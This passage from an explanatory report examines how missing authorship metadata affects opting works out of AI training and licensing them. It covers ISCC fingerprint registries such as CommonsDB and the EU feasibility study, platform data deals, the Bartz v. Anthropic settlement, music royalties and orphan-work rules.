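| C2PA manifest | None found |
| Creator | Empty |
| Rightsholder | Empty |
| Licence | Empty |

The first three entries are enough to look up the host's robots.txt rules on the day of collection, and the hash will find exact duplicates. The empty fields at the bottom block other checks:

- **Requests by name.** If the agency sends the developer a list of its photographers and asks it to leave out their work, a search of the creator column won't find the scan.
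- **Reservations made elsewhere.** The agency may have reserved its rights on its own website, but nothing connects that reservation to this record.
- **Licences.** If the fan had posted the scan under a Creative Commons licence, the developer couldn't check whether the fan had any right to grant it.
- **Expiry.** Copyright in the EU normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, a date nobody can work out for an unknown author.

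A record should also show whether a field is empty because the dataset's builders never looked for the information, looked and found none, or found it and discarded it. A later auditor can download the page again in the first case and go back to the builders' source files in the third. CommonPool's builders never looked for a creator, so a blank there is no evidence that the page had no credit line. Recording the reason in a column with three possible values would add very little to the size of a dataset.

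The fan's account name should go in a separate field, marked as the uploader, so that nobody mistakes the fan for the creator. The agency can find the scan only if it can compare the developer's copies of the pictures with its own originals.

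## Registries of works and content fingerprints

A registry keeps an owner's wishes in a database outside the file, so a website cannot strip them by re-saving a picture. But an AI developer has to match its copy to the right entry. The first large registry for AI training did this with web addresses. Newer ones use content fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the picture, text or recording itself, so that similar copies get similar codes.

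### Spawning's list of addresses

Spawning, a start-up co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, began collecting artists' opt-outs in 2022. Artists could use its search engine, Have I Been Trained?, to find their pictures in LAION-5B and mark them for exclusion. They could also use a browser extension or opt out a whole domain. The entries became the Do Not Train registry, and Spawning gave developers a free software package that checked the registry while they downloaded training data.

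Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains why each entry was the address of a media file. A developer who trains on LAION-5B downloads the pictures from their addresses, without visiting the original pages and usually without reading any robots.txt file. Checking the registry at download also lets an artist who opts out years after the crawl keep a picture out of the next model.

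Each copy of a work has its own web address, and Spawning acknowledged that owners had to register a work separately at each place that hosted it. An illustrator with 200 pictures, each reposted five times, would need 1,200 entries, plus one for each new repost.

By spring 2023 Spawning claimed more than a billion opt-outs, and Stability AI had promised to respect them when training Stable Diffusion 3. Much of that total came from platforms and picture agencies that opted out in bulk, so it is a poor measure of how many artists took part. It also counts web addresses rather than works. Bitkom objected that Spawning had no robust check on identity or ownership, so anyone could register other people's pictures.

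Spawning appears to have largely abandoned the project. Bitkom reported downtime at the registry in January 2026, and Open Future thought that ai.txt, Spawning's companion file for websites, was no longer maintained. If a registry goes offline, its entries stop having any effect, and the artists who registered may never find out.

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. The tool would use machine learning to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025, but TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that the company had missed the date and that former staff did not remember the tool as a priority. It does not appear to have been released since. Media Manager would have covered only OpenAI's models, so creators would have had to identify their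 works and state their preferences again for every other developer.

### How the ISCC works

The ordinary hash in the record of the fan's scan can find only exact duplicates. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open-source system that became an ISO standard in 2024, combines a hash of this kind with several codes that change only slightly when the content does. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a post on the publisher's copyright blog, lists five layers:

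| Layer | Computed from | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-code | Title and description, where they exist | Entries with similar titles |
| Semantic-code | The meaning of the content | Works on the same subject |
| Content-code | The picture, text, sound or video itself | Copies that look, read or sound alike |
| Data-code | The file's raw bytes | Files that share most of their data |
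| Instance-code | The file's raw bytes | Exact copies only |

The content-code matters most for scraped works, which seldom keep their titles and rarely stay byte-for-byte the same. For a picture, the software computes it in three steps:

1. It shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and removes the colour.
2. It breaks the result down into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine, and keeps the 64 broadest.
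3. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each that is weaker.

The resulting code is a string of 64 binary digits. Saving the picture in another format or at half the size changes the fine detail but hardly affects the broad patterns, so nearly all the digits stay the same. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions where their codes differ.

A fingerprint match needs a limit on how many bits can differ. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in 32 places on average, but a few pairs would differ in far fewer by chance. The table shows how often that would happen, for a single comparison and for a search of a registry with 6.5 million entries.

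| Differences allowed | One unrelated entry matches | Any of 6.5 million unrelated entries matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | 1 in 4 million |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 0.18% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 6% |
| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | 77% |

With a limit of eight differences, about one unrelated picture in 550 would wrongly match something in the whole registry, even though a false match between any one pair is very unlikely. With a limit of twelve, most unrelated pictures would match something. The true rates are probably higher, because real photographs resemble one another more than random codes do, especially portraits against a plain background or products on white. The standard allows longer codes, up to 256 digits, which make chance matches far rarer but take more storage.

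### What a fingerprint misses

Fingerprints do not depend on embedded fields, so they still work after a file's metadata is stripped. They also tolerate the other changes that web publishing usually makes, such as new file names, new formats, compression and small edits. Wolters Kluwer lists cropping among the changes they tolerate, but only a light crop leaves the broad patterns mostly in place.

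The chess champion's portrait is harder to match because the fan scanned a whole magazine page. A fingerprint of that page also covers the headline and columns of text, so it would probably not match the agency's original. A program could find and fingerprint each picture within an image, but this would take much more computing for every file.

Short texts and excerpts are difficult for a similar reason. For text, the ISCC software removes spaces and punctuation, lists every run of 13 characters and condenses the list into a code. Two texts that share most of these fragments get similar codes. The figures below are averages for 64-digit codes and assume that no text repeats a fragment.

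| Texts compared | Fragments in common | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| A 3,000-letter article and a copy with one wrong letter | 99% | 0.3 |
| A 40-letter headline and a copy with one wrong letter | 37% | 20 |
| A 20,000-letter story and a 500-letter quotation from it | 2% | 31 |
| Two unrelated texts | 0% | 32 |

The quotation is almost indistinguishable from unrelated text, although every word comes from the story. A single typo in the middle of the headline loses the match. Registering each paragraph separately would catch more quotations, but it would make the registry many times larger and produce more false matches.

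Fingerprints are needed most for short posts and comments, which make up much of the unsigned text on the web. A long article usually has a publisher whom a developer can find without a fingerprint.

A matching code also doesn't prove that two files contain the same work. Keller, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) stress in *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1* that ISCC codes come from particular digital files and can signal that the files are similar, but cannot establish that they are versions of one work. A translation of a novel is legally tied to the original but shares no fragments of text with it. Conversely, two tourists who photograph the same cathedral from the same spot may get similar codes, though each owns their own picture.

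### Registering a work and checking a dataset

The agency would register the portrait by computing its ISCC, creating an entry and recording its opt-out there. It could compute the code on its own machine, even in a web browser, without uploading the picture. A developer would download a file, compute its code in the same way and look up the code. Wolters Kluwer says both procedures can be fully automated, with bulk connections for large catalogues and online forms for individuals.

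The agency can also change its preference later. Because the registry stores the preference, one update applies to every copy that a developer checks afterwards, including copies collected years before. A developer could therefore recheck an old dataset before each new training run. The developer could also reread the robots.txt file behind each of a billion picture addresses, but Spawning warns that this would be slow and expensive. Updating the registry would not affect models that are already trained.

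A developer needs the file before it can compute the fingerprint, so unlike a site-level rule, a fingerprint check cannot prevent the first download. The developer also still has its other duties when it uses a registry, since a rightsholder who never registered may have objected in robots.txt or in the file.

### How many matches would be right

The usefulness of a match depends heavily on how many works people have registered. Suppose a developer checks 1 billion images, and the fingerprints detect 90% of the registered ones and mistakenly match 0.1% of the others to an entry. These rates are invented.

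| | 0.01% of images registered | 1% of images registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered images | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Correct matches | 90,000 | 9 million |
| Wrong matches | 999,900 | 990,000 |
| Share of matches that are right | 8.3% | 90.1% |

When few images are registered, only 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 999,900) = 8.3% of matches are correct, because the almost one billion unregistered images produce far more wrong matches than the registered images produce right ones. The matching software is equally accurate in both columns.

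How much false matches matter depends on what the developer does with a match. If it drops every matching image, it loses about a million images it could have used, or one in a thousand, which would hardly affect the model. But if each match triggered a payment or a credit, about eleven in twelve would go to the wrong person. A registry used only for exclusion can therefore accept looser matches than one used for licensing.

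The second column is also optimistic, because its figures are based on an error rate that stays at 0.1% while the registry grows a hundredfold. Each new entry gives every unrelated image another chance of a wrong match. If the rate rose to 1%, there would be 9.9 million wrong matches, and fewer than half of all matches would be right. An operator could offset this with longer codes or a stricter limit, though with a stricter limit it would miss more altered copies.

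### The European Commission's study

The European Commission published a feasibility study of an EU opt-out registry in July 2026. In its tender notice, the Commission had asked for an assessment of a registry of individual works, run either centrally or as a network, and valued the contract at €300,000 (European Commission, 2025). The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

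They found that existing ways of opting out were fragmented, unevenly applied and often ineffective, and that developers received contradictory signals. They thought a fingerprint-based registry could help, particularly "where metadata is missing or unreliable", and proposed using the ISCC. Identifiers such as ISBN and ISRC would keep their current role, and a registry entry could include them alongside the fingerprint.

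The study claims somewhat more for the ISCC than its past performance supports. According to a passage Pinsent Masons quotes, the code allows the same work to be recognised across different platforms, formats and publications. That is reasonable for a re-saved photograph, but Keller and colleagues' warning about similar files applies to other cases, such as new editions.

Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the proposed registry would have a central search service linked to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. These bodies could include collecting societies, which license works and collect royalties for their members. The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which already runs the EU's trade mark register, would run the central service. The study also describes a separate list of websites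 whose owners have opted out, which a crawler could check before fetching anything.

The registry would not store the works, sell licences or decide who owns them. The study covers procedures for complaints and disputes and sets out indicative cost scenarios. STM, a trade association of academic and professional publishers, concluded in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain, and would not settle how far AI companies will comply with opt-outs. The second objection applies to every scheme of this kind, but a registry does make compliance easier to check, because an auditor with access to the training data can run the same search as the developer.

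The Commission has moved slowly since then. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office, reported only that the Commission would consider possible next steps. In September a Commission official announced plans for a pilot with EUIPO. The Commission then opened a wider consultation on copyright, including the use of protected works in AI, which ran until 3 November (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). Creative Commons responded by proposing a standard for opt-outs and an EU registry. The Commission does not appear to have set a start date for the pilot or decided whether to build a full registry.

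### What CommonsDB showed

The best practical evidence comes from CommonsDB, a pilot registry of public domain and openly licensed works that the EU co-funded and that ran for 18 months until July 2026. Open Future led it with Liccium, a company that builds registry software, and three partners from the cultural and academic sectors. The registry accepted only two standard statements that mark a work as free of copyright restrictions and two Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use and adaptation.

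CommonsDB aimed for five million entries. It had 250,000 by January 2026 (McCarthy and Keller, 2026, *CommonsDB Feasibility Study*) and about 6.5 million by its final conference in September. The entries came from five suppliers: the Europeana Foundation, Wikimedia Sverige, the Rijksmuseum, the National Gallery of Denmark and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. Each entry is a declaration about a file, so two museums that each declare a scan of the same engraving add two entries.

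Computing turned out to be a minor problem for CommonsDB. *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration of all 6.5 million records running on an ordinary Mac mini. Users can keep a synchronised copy of the whole registry, so a developer would not have to send a query across the internet for every picture. This is a good sign for an opt-out registry, although one that covered a large share of the web would be thousands of times bigger and would have to search for similar codes, which takes more work than looking up an exact one.

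Establishing identity was harder because every supplier had to sign its declarations with a certificate that meets the EU's rules on electronic identification, so that users could see who made each claim. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) argue that the organisations that know the works should run their own registries, because they can check claims and correct mistakes. Public bodies would set standards, certify the registries and combine their records into one view. Keller and Posth propose EUIPO for this role. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) highlights their remark that "identity is the hard part" and their finding that the necessary credentials are still rare among institutions that hold relevant collections. Few freelance illustrators are likely to have them either.

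The federated approach has some support outside the project. In Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, the engineer Thom Vaughan argues that a code anyone can compute could link Europe's many rights databases without prior agreement on who issues the identifiers. EUIPO's study of those databases also recommended connecting them instead of replacing them. It is unsettled who should run the connected system, and Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) called building the registry "the easier part".

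CommonsDB is a favourable test because its suppliers were established institutions that described their own collections, and nobody stood to make money from a false entry. An opt-out registry would have to accept entries from millions of strangers about works with commercial value.

### An entry needs the right person behind it

Suppose the fan had cropped the scan to the portrait alone and registered the crop the day after posting it, and the agency registered its original a year later. The two fingerprints are close enough to match, so a developer who looks up either file finds both entries. If both parties have objected to training, the developer leaves the picture out and the conflict does no harm. If the fan has allowed training but the agency has objected, the developer needs to know which of them is entitled to decide.

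The fingerprint can reveal this conflict between the fan and the agency but not resolve it. The registration date doesn't help because the fan registered first, and neither does proof of identity, since the fan may also hold a valid certificate. To resolve the conflict, the agency needs to produce its contract with the photographer for someone to read.

CommonsDB's software detects conflicting declarations and refers them to the suppliers to correct, and no central body settles disputes. McCarthy and Keller say this keeps each supplier accountable for its records. Two museums that disagree about the age of an engraving will probably resolve it themselves, but an agency and a fan who make conflicting declarations may not, particularly if the fan doesn't reply.

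YouTube has dealt with the problem for years in Content ID, which compares uploads with fingerprints that rightsholders supply. It admits only rightsholders who meet its criteria, mainly large ones with valuable catalogues. In the first half of 2021, Content ID generated more than 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won 60% of those disputes. The low dispute rate suggests most claims were sound, though some uploaders may not have bothered to object. But YouTube achieved this partly by excluding most individual creators, whereas an EU registry is meant to be open to any rightsholder.

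An opt-out registry that accepted only objections could use weaker ownership checks, since a false objection does far less harm than a false permission. The operator could let anyone with a confirmed email address object, and require proof of ownership only from people who want to withdraw someone else's objection, grant permission or receive payment. The operator would still need to limit false objections, because someone could block a rival's whole catalogue or claim thousands of public-domain paintings.

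### Bitkom's objections

In January 2026, Bitkom criticised registries and ISCC matching in its assessment of Spawning's registry and two others on the EU's list of candidate opt-out protocols. The Commission's study came out six months later, but both it and CommonsDB are relevant to most of Bitkom's points.

| Bitkom's objection | What the study proposes or CommonsDB did |
|---|---|
| A central registry is a single point of failure | Spread registration among many bodies; let users keep full local copies |
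| Checking works one by one is too slow for the web | Automate the checks and run them on a local copy |
| A single fingerprinting method is brittle | Use the ISCC alongside existing identifiers and other opt-outs |
| ISCC codes collide, and nobody has defined what counts as a match | Rely on several layers of code |
| Registries confirm who signed, not who owns the work | Leave ownership outside the registry, with a procedure for disputes |

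The first two objections now look weak. A developer with a synchronised copy of the registry can keep working when the central service fails, though the developer would receive new opt-outs late.

Bitkom's fourth point is stronger. Even small error rates produce many mistakes across billions of files, as the example above shows. Several layers of code do not help when only the content-code survives copying. An operator would have to publish its matching rule and measure the errors on a sample of scraped files. Otherwise two developers could check the same picture against the same registry and reach different answers. A pilot could measure the errors cheaply by registering a few thousand pictures and looking for them in CommonPool.

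The study largely concedes the point about ownership. Its proposal to register works through collecting societies and national bodies would help, because a society knows its members and often has a record of their works. Individuals who belong to no such body would still have to vouch for themselves.

### Why the UK shelved its opt-out plan

The UK government considered a "do not train" registry as part of a broader plan. In a consultation paper of December 2024, it favoured letting developers train on works they could lawfully access unless the rightsholder had opted out in a machine-readable form. A year later, it reported in a progress statement that only 3% of respondents to its online survey backed this option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

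According to Pinsent Masons, respondents objected that opting out would be a heavy burden for individuals and small businesses, and impossible across many platforms and copies. The government was also concerned that existing tools were not standardised or accessible enough and did not offer fine enough control. It has shelved the opt-out plan while it gathers more evidence, and says it will not change copyright law until it is confident that reform will meet its objectives.

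Fingerprints address part of this criticism. The illustrator would make 200 entries instead of 1,200 and would not have to look for reposts. A bulk tool could reduce the work to one upload. But the illustrator would still have to hear about the registry, prove their identity and keep the entries up to date. Most of the artists whom Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed had never even heard of robots.txt.

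A registry also cannot help creators who do not register their works. If 60% of the owners in the earlier example object to training but only 1% of all images are registered, a search that finds 90% of the registered images excludes 0.9% of the dataset, or 15 of every 1,000 images whose owners object. For the other 985, the search returns no match or the wrong one.

Registration by intermediaries is the most promising way to increase the number of registered works. A collecting society could enter its members' whole catalogues at once, and a photo platform could offer registration when someone uploads a picture. However, the person uploading a picture may not own the rights to it, as when a fan uploads a scan. Collecting societies know more about who owns what, but few people who write unsigned posts belong to one.

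## What missing authorship does to licensing and payment

A refusal only has to reach the developer, but a licence requires someone entitled to sign it, and a payment requires someone to receive it. Developers who pay for training data have mostly avoided searching for individual authors by dealing with companies that control large collections.

### Why developers sign with hosts and publishers

When the discussion site Reddit filed to go public in February 2024, it disclosed contracts worth $203 million in total for access to its users' posts, running for two to three years. The site then held more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments, so the price was about

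$203 million ÷ 17 billion = 1.2 cents per item,

and less if the count includes posts that users added while the contracts ran. No developer could find and pay a writer for that sum, even if every account had a verified name. A single contract with Reddit takes the place of many millions of tiny ones.

Books are easier to license through publishers, which know who their authors are and already pay them royalties. In November 2024 HarperCollins agreed to license some older non-fiction titles to a technology company for three years. It asked each author first and offered $2,500 a title, keeping the same amount for itself. But a publisher that owns the rights outright does not have to ask. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024, and many Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had consulted them.

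Creators without such an intermediary have little to sell. In a 2025 study of generative AI, EUIPO warned that smaller rightsholders may be unable to negotiate fair terms unless the market develops standard practices and transparent rates, according to CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs*.

### How permission passes through a platform

Suppose a Reddit user writes a long post about restoring old radios and pastes in two paragraphs from a magazine. Permission for the post has to pass through these steps:

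1. **From the magazine's writer to the user.** Nothing passes here, because the user copies the paragraphs without asking.
2. **From the user to Reddit.** Under Reddit's user agreement, the user keeps ownership of the post but grants Reddit a perpetual, irrevocable licence, which Reddit may pass on to others. The user also promises to hold all the necessary rights, lets Reddit remove metadata from the post, and waives any claim to attribution.
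3. **From Reddit to the AI company.** Reddit sells access on terms that the two companies negotiate.

The user's wishes stop counting at the second step, because the agreement offers no way to accept display on the site and refuse AI training, and deleting the post later does not cancel the licence. The magazine writer is left out earlier, at the first step, where the user's promise is false for the pasted paragraphs. Reddit therefore gets no rights in those paragraphs and has none to pass on. The AI company has paid for a licence that doesn't cover part of what it receives, and nothing in the data marks which part.

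Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, publishes its users' posts under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may reuse an answer, even commercially, if they credit its author and share any adaptation on the same terms. But it is unsettled whether training a model on thousands of answers requires crediting their authors, and the site's terms also give the company a perpetual right to use the posts commercially. After the site announced a deal with an AI company, some users began deleting their old contributions and were banned for it, according to Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

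Platforms defend these deals by arguing that users accepted the terms, that hosting and moderation cost money, and that the realistic alternative is scraping without payment or conditions. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company did not need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Reddit requires its licensees to respect users' deletions, which a scraper has no obligation to do. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping the site without a licence, it relied on its user agreement rather than copyright, which belongs to the users.

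Users object that they accepted the terms years before anyone sold forum posts for AI training, that they could not negotiate, and that they receive none of the money. The platforms' defence is probably sufficient under contract law for text that users wrote themselves, but clicking "accept" in 2012 is weak evidence that somebody agreed to let their posts train a chatbot.

Reddit records which account wrote each comment, so it could let account holders refuse training, or share revenue with them, without publishing anyone's identity. Missing names are therefore not the main obstacle to licensing or payment. Whether a pseudonymous account holder can legally consent is a separate question.

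### How seven million files became 482,460 books

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest attempt so far to trace copied files to people who can be paid. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to owners of books it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The money compensates for the downloading. Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use, and Anthropic stated in the settlement that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

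The authors' lawyers had to work out which books were in the files and who owned them. The approximate figures below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, and the final count comes from its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | About 7 million |
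| Duplicates | About 3 million |
| Different works | About 4 million |
| Of these, not in English | About 2.5 million |
| Works that qualified for payment | 482,460 |

About 12% of the different works qualified. Each had to meet three conditions:

- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, which is Amazon's own product number.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
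- The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication.

Timely registration matters because US law then allows statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. It also makes the facts on the certificate, including the author's name, presumptively true. The lawyers and their experts found registrations using ISBNs, which they extracted from the text of the files and from the pirate libraries' catalogues. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that they then took publishers, titles and authors from book-trade databases and the registered author and claimant from the Copyright Office. They checked many entries by hand. *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a draft filed for the judge to sign, described matching by author name or title alone as "difficult,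 costly, and prone to error".

Once a book had passed these checks, finding someone to notify was easy. The settlement administrator collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. It sent notices to 594,945 possible owners and had contact details for all but 86 of the works. For 99.5% of the works, at least one notice did not come back as undeliverable.

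### Which books dropped out for lack of identification

About 3.5 million works failed to qualify, most of them for other reasons. Owners had not registered most of the non-English books or many of the 1.5 million English ones. Other works were registered too late or survived only as empty, corrupted or incomplete files. Some books had no ISBN or ASIN, but the court's notice includes no count of them, so the number excluded for that reason alone is unknown.

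The author of an unregistered book is often well known. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that foreign rightsholders register less often because they don't need registration for basic protection. In other cases the publisher forgot to register the book. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors who lost their share of the settlement because it never registered their books, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the US writers' organisation. Owners of books that are not on the settlement's list keep their right to sue.

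Books3, a third pirate collection, is the clear case of book owners being excluded because identifying information was missing. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from it in early 2021. LibGen's files were ordinary ebooks, generally with a cover that showed the title and author, but Books3 had only the extracted text and a filename for each book. In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup refused to let the owners of the Books3 books sue as a group, because thinner metadata and less complete files would make identifying titles and authors "too problematic".

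Few owners may have lost money because of this refusal. An expert who looked for 82 popular titles found at least 65 of them in each of the three collections, so many books in Books3 were probably also in LibGen or PiLiMi. But a forum post or a holiday photograph has no ISBN and is almost never registered, so a settlement with these conditions would exclude nearly everything in a web-scraped dataset.

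### How the settlement money is divided

Spread over all the listed works, $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 each before costs. The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, well below the $187.5 million they had asked for, and approved up to $20.9 million for expenses and $45,000 for the three lead claimants. By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Only claimed works receive a share, so before interest each should get about

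($1,500 million − $122.5 million) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,127.

If owners had claimed every work, the figure would have been about $2,855. The extra $272 per book comes from unclaimed works. Owners had formally withdrawn only 1,802 works, so at least 40,000 unclaimed works belonged to people who did nothing. Their shares, about $115 million, go to the owners who filed claims, yet those who did nothing have still lost the right to sue Anthropic over the downloading. These figures assume that the administrator accepts every claim and that no more arrived after April.

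By default, an author and a trade or university press each receive half of a book's payment. Co-authors divide the author's half. Self-published authors, and those who have recovered their rights from a publisher, can claim the whole sum. Educational publishers' contracts vary too much for a standard split, so each payment is divided according to the book's contract. If the claimants cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides, with no appeal.

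Even after this matching, people disagreed about who owned what. In September 2026 the administrator showed claimants what others had claimed for the same books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from a blog that warns writers about bad practice in publishing, reported that publishers were making incorrect claims on authors' shares. The administrator first gave claimants 30 days to settle such differences, then extended the period to 60. As of 29 October, the Authors Guild expected the first payments in the week of 23 November. Anthropic's last instalment is due in September 2027.

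### What happens to royalties with no match

The US music industry has had the same problem for longer. A 2018 law created a blanket licence, administered by the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), that lets streaming services use any released song, even if nobody knows who wrote it.

Before the system started in January 2021, streaming services had kept royalties that they couldn't match to an owner. Twenty of them handed over $424.4 million, according to Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties*. The MLC now puts the total at $397 million. By early 2026 it had matched and paid out more than $229 million of this, nearly 58%, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). About $168 million still had no confirmed owner.

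The MLC does better with newer royalties, matching about nine in ten. Anyone can search its database of more than 50 million songs for free, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective has distributed $3bn+ to songwriters and publishers*. No comparable list exists for photographs or online writing.

Congress decided in advance who should get royalties that remain unmatched or unclaimed. The MLC (2026) plans to start distributing them, with interest, in early 2027, one month of listening at a time, beginning with January 2021. The owners of matched songs will share each service's remaining royalties for a month in proportion to what their songs earned on that service. If a publisher's songs earned 20% of a service's matched royalties that month, the publisher will receive 20% of that service's remaining royalties.

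A songwriter whose song nobody matched gets nothing from these distributions, although the song earned part of the money. Successful publishers with well-kept catalogues get the most. BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* (2026) reports that the missing songwriters are more likely to be self-published, so the MLC has been urging self-published writers to check their registrations before the first payments. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reports that the US Copyright Office renewed the MLC's mandate in June 2026 but recommended changes to how the MLC discloses match rates.

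### Licences that pay first and identify later

Two kinds of scheme could give AI developers a similar blanket permission. One is extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries developed in the 1960s, mainly for broadcasting. A collecting society that represents a substantial share of the authors in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to authors who never joined. Non-members must receive equal treatment and may opt out. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states adopt such schemes. Spain drafted one for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew it in early 2025 after creators protested.

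A statutory licence goes further, because the law itself gives the permission. In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's government proposed one for AI training. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and authors could not refuse. In return, developers that earned money from their models would pay a share of the revenue to a new central body, which would distribute it through existing organisations of rightsholders. Authors outside those organisations could register their works to receive a share. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

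Both schemes let a developer use an unsigned work legally without searching for its owner, but the collecting body still has to decide where the money goes. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for 100 million works, or 10 cents each, and the collecting body can identify the owners of 20 million. If it divides all the money among those owners, they receive 50 cents per work, 40 cents of which was paid for works whose owners it couldn't identify.

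The society's registered members would therefore gain at the expense of every author it failed to find. The hypothetical 20% may be too high for web data, because few pictures include a licensor's address.

A society could avoid this by holding the money for missing authors, although it would eventually have to find another use for whatever went unclaimed. EU law treats royalties as non-distributable if a society has not found their owners within three years, and lets member states direct them to social, cultural and educational activities for rightsholders. Grants for young photographers would at least not reward the society's existing members in proportion to their success. Alternatively, the developer could pay only for works with identified owners, but then unsigned works would be free and developers would have a reason to prefer them.

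Authors want more than money. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence may satisfy some financial interests without tracing individual works, but a writer who wants a reputation depends on credit. An unidentified author under a blanket licence may receive neither payment nor credit.

The European Commission has not chosen between these models. In its reply to Parliament, it said only that it would explore whether new measures were needed to help rightsholders and AI developers agree on licences, considering both individual and collective licensing.

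### What it costs to look for one owner

EU law has a procedure for orphan works, which are works still in copyright whose owners nobody can identify or find. The 2012 Orphan Works Directive lets libraries, museums, archives and public broadcasters digitise such works and put them online. The institution must first carry out a diligent search, normally in the country where the work first appeared, using sources such as library catalogues, publishers' associations and collecting societies. It then records the result in a database that EUIPO runs. An owner who turns up later can end the orphan status and claim compensation.

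An AI company cannot use this exception, because it covers only these institutions and their public-interest work. It also excludes photographs published on their own, which make up much of what image models learn from. The UK has a broader scheme open to commercial users, but the applicant must search diligently for the owner of each work separately. The Intellectual Property Office then grants a licence for a fee paid in advance and holds the money for eight years in case the owner appears.

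For *Seeking New Landscapes*, a 2011 study for the British Library, Barbara Stratton tried to clear the rights in 140 books published between 1870 and 2010. A search took four hours per book on average, and nearly a third of the books were orphan works. At that rate, clearing 500,000 books would take 2 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of work for one person.

At an assumed rate of $25 an hour for a researcher, each search costs $100. That is affordable for a book with a $3,127 payment, but it is more than 8,000 times what Reddit's licensees paid for a comment. Searches for photographs and posts would probably also take longer than for books, because a book usually has a title page to start from.

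Stratton also tested ARROW, a system that linked the catalogues of libraries, publishers and collecting societies. ARROW cut the work to less than five minutes per title. The saving came from connected records, so only works that already had them could benefit.

### EUIPO's map of rights databases

A study EUIPO published on 28 May 2026 found that information about works, authors and owners is scattered over many separate databases across the EU, according to the European Commission's *New EUIPO Study Paves the Way for Easier Access to Copyright Information* (2026). Music, film, publishing and software each developed their own practices. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study* reports that industries and countries use standard identifiers such as the ISBN and ISRC unevenly. The results include duplicate and inconsistent records, higher licensing costs and uncertainty about who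 owns what.

EUIPO proposes to connect the existing databases through a service called CopyrightView. The databases' operators would keep control of their data. Users could look up rights information for licensing, payment or enforcement, and check whether an owner had reserved their rights. Stakeholders broadly support the idea, provided that it doesn't duplicate what they already run. An expert group will work out the details with the help of further feasibility studies.

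Technical standards alone will not be enough, because data protection law and other legal rules limit what the operators may share, and owners need a reason to keep their entries accurate. The prospect of payment could give them one, as it has in music. CopyrightView could then shorten searches for published books, recordings and films, much as ARROW did. It would not help with forum comments, which have no identifiers and no entries in the databases to be connected.

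## Who can consent for anonymous and pseudonymous work

A forum comment with no identifier and no database entry still has an author, who normally owns the copyright in it. Copyright law does not require authors to name themselves. Who can give or refuse permission depends partly on why the name is missing, which an empty author field doesn't show.

### Why there is no name

Some authors leave their names off on purpose. On Archive of Our Own (AO3), a fan fiction site with nearly 18.5 million works (Cole, 2026, *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*), most writers publish under a username. They can also display "Anonymous" instead of the username and still control the story through their account. Or they can "orphan" the story, which permanently moves it to a shared account and can erase their username from it. They still own the copyright to an orphaned story but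 have given up the easiest way to prove it.

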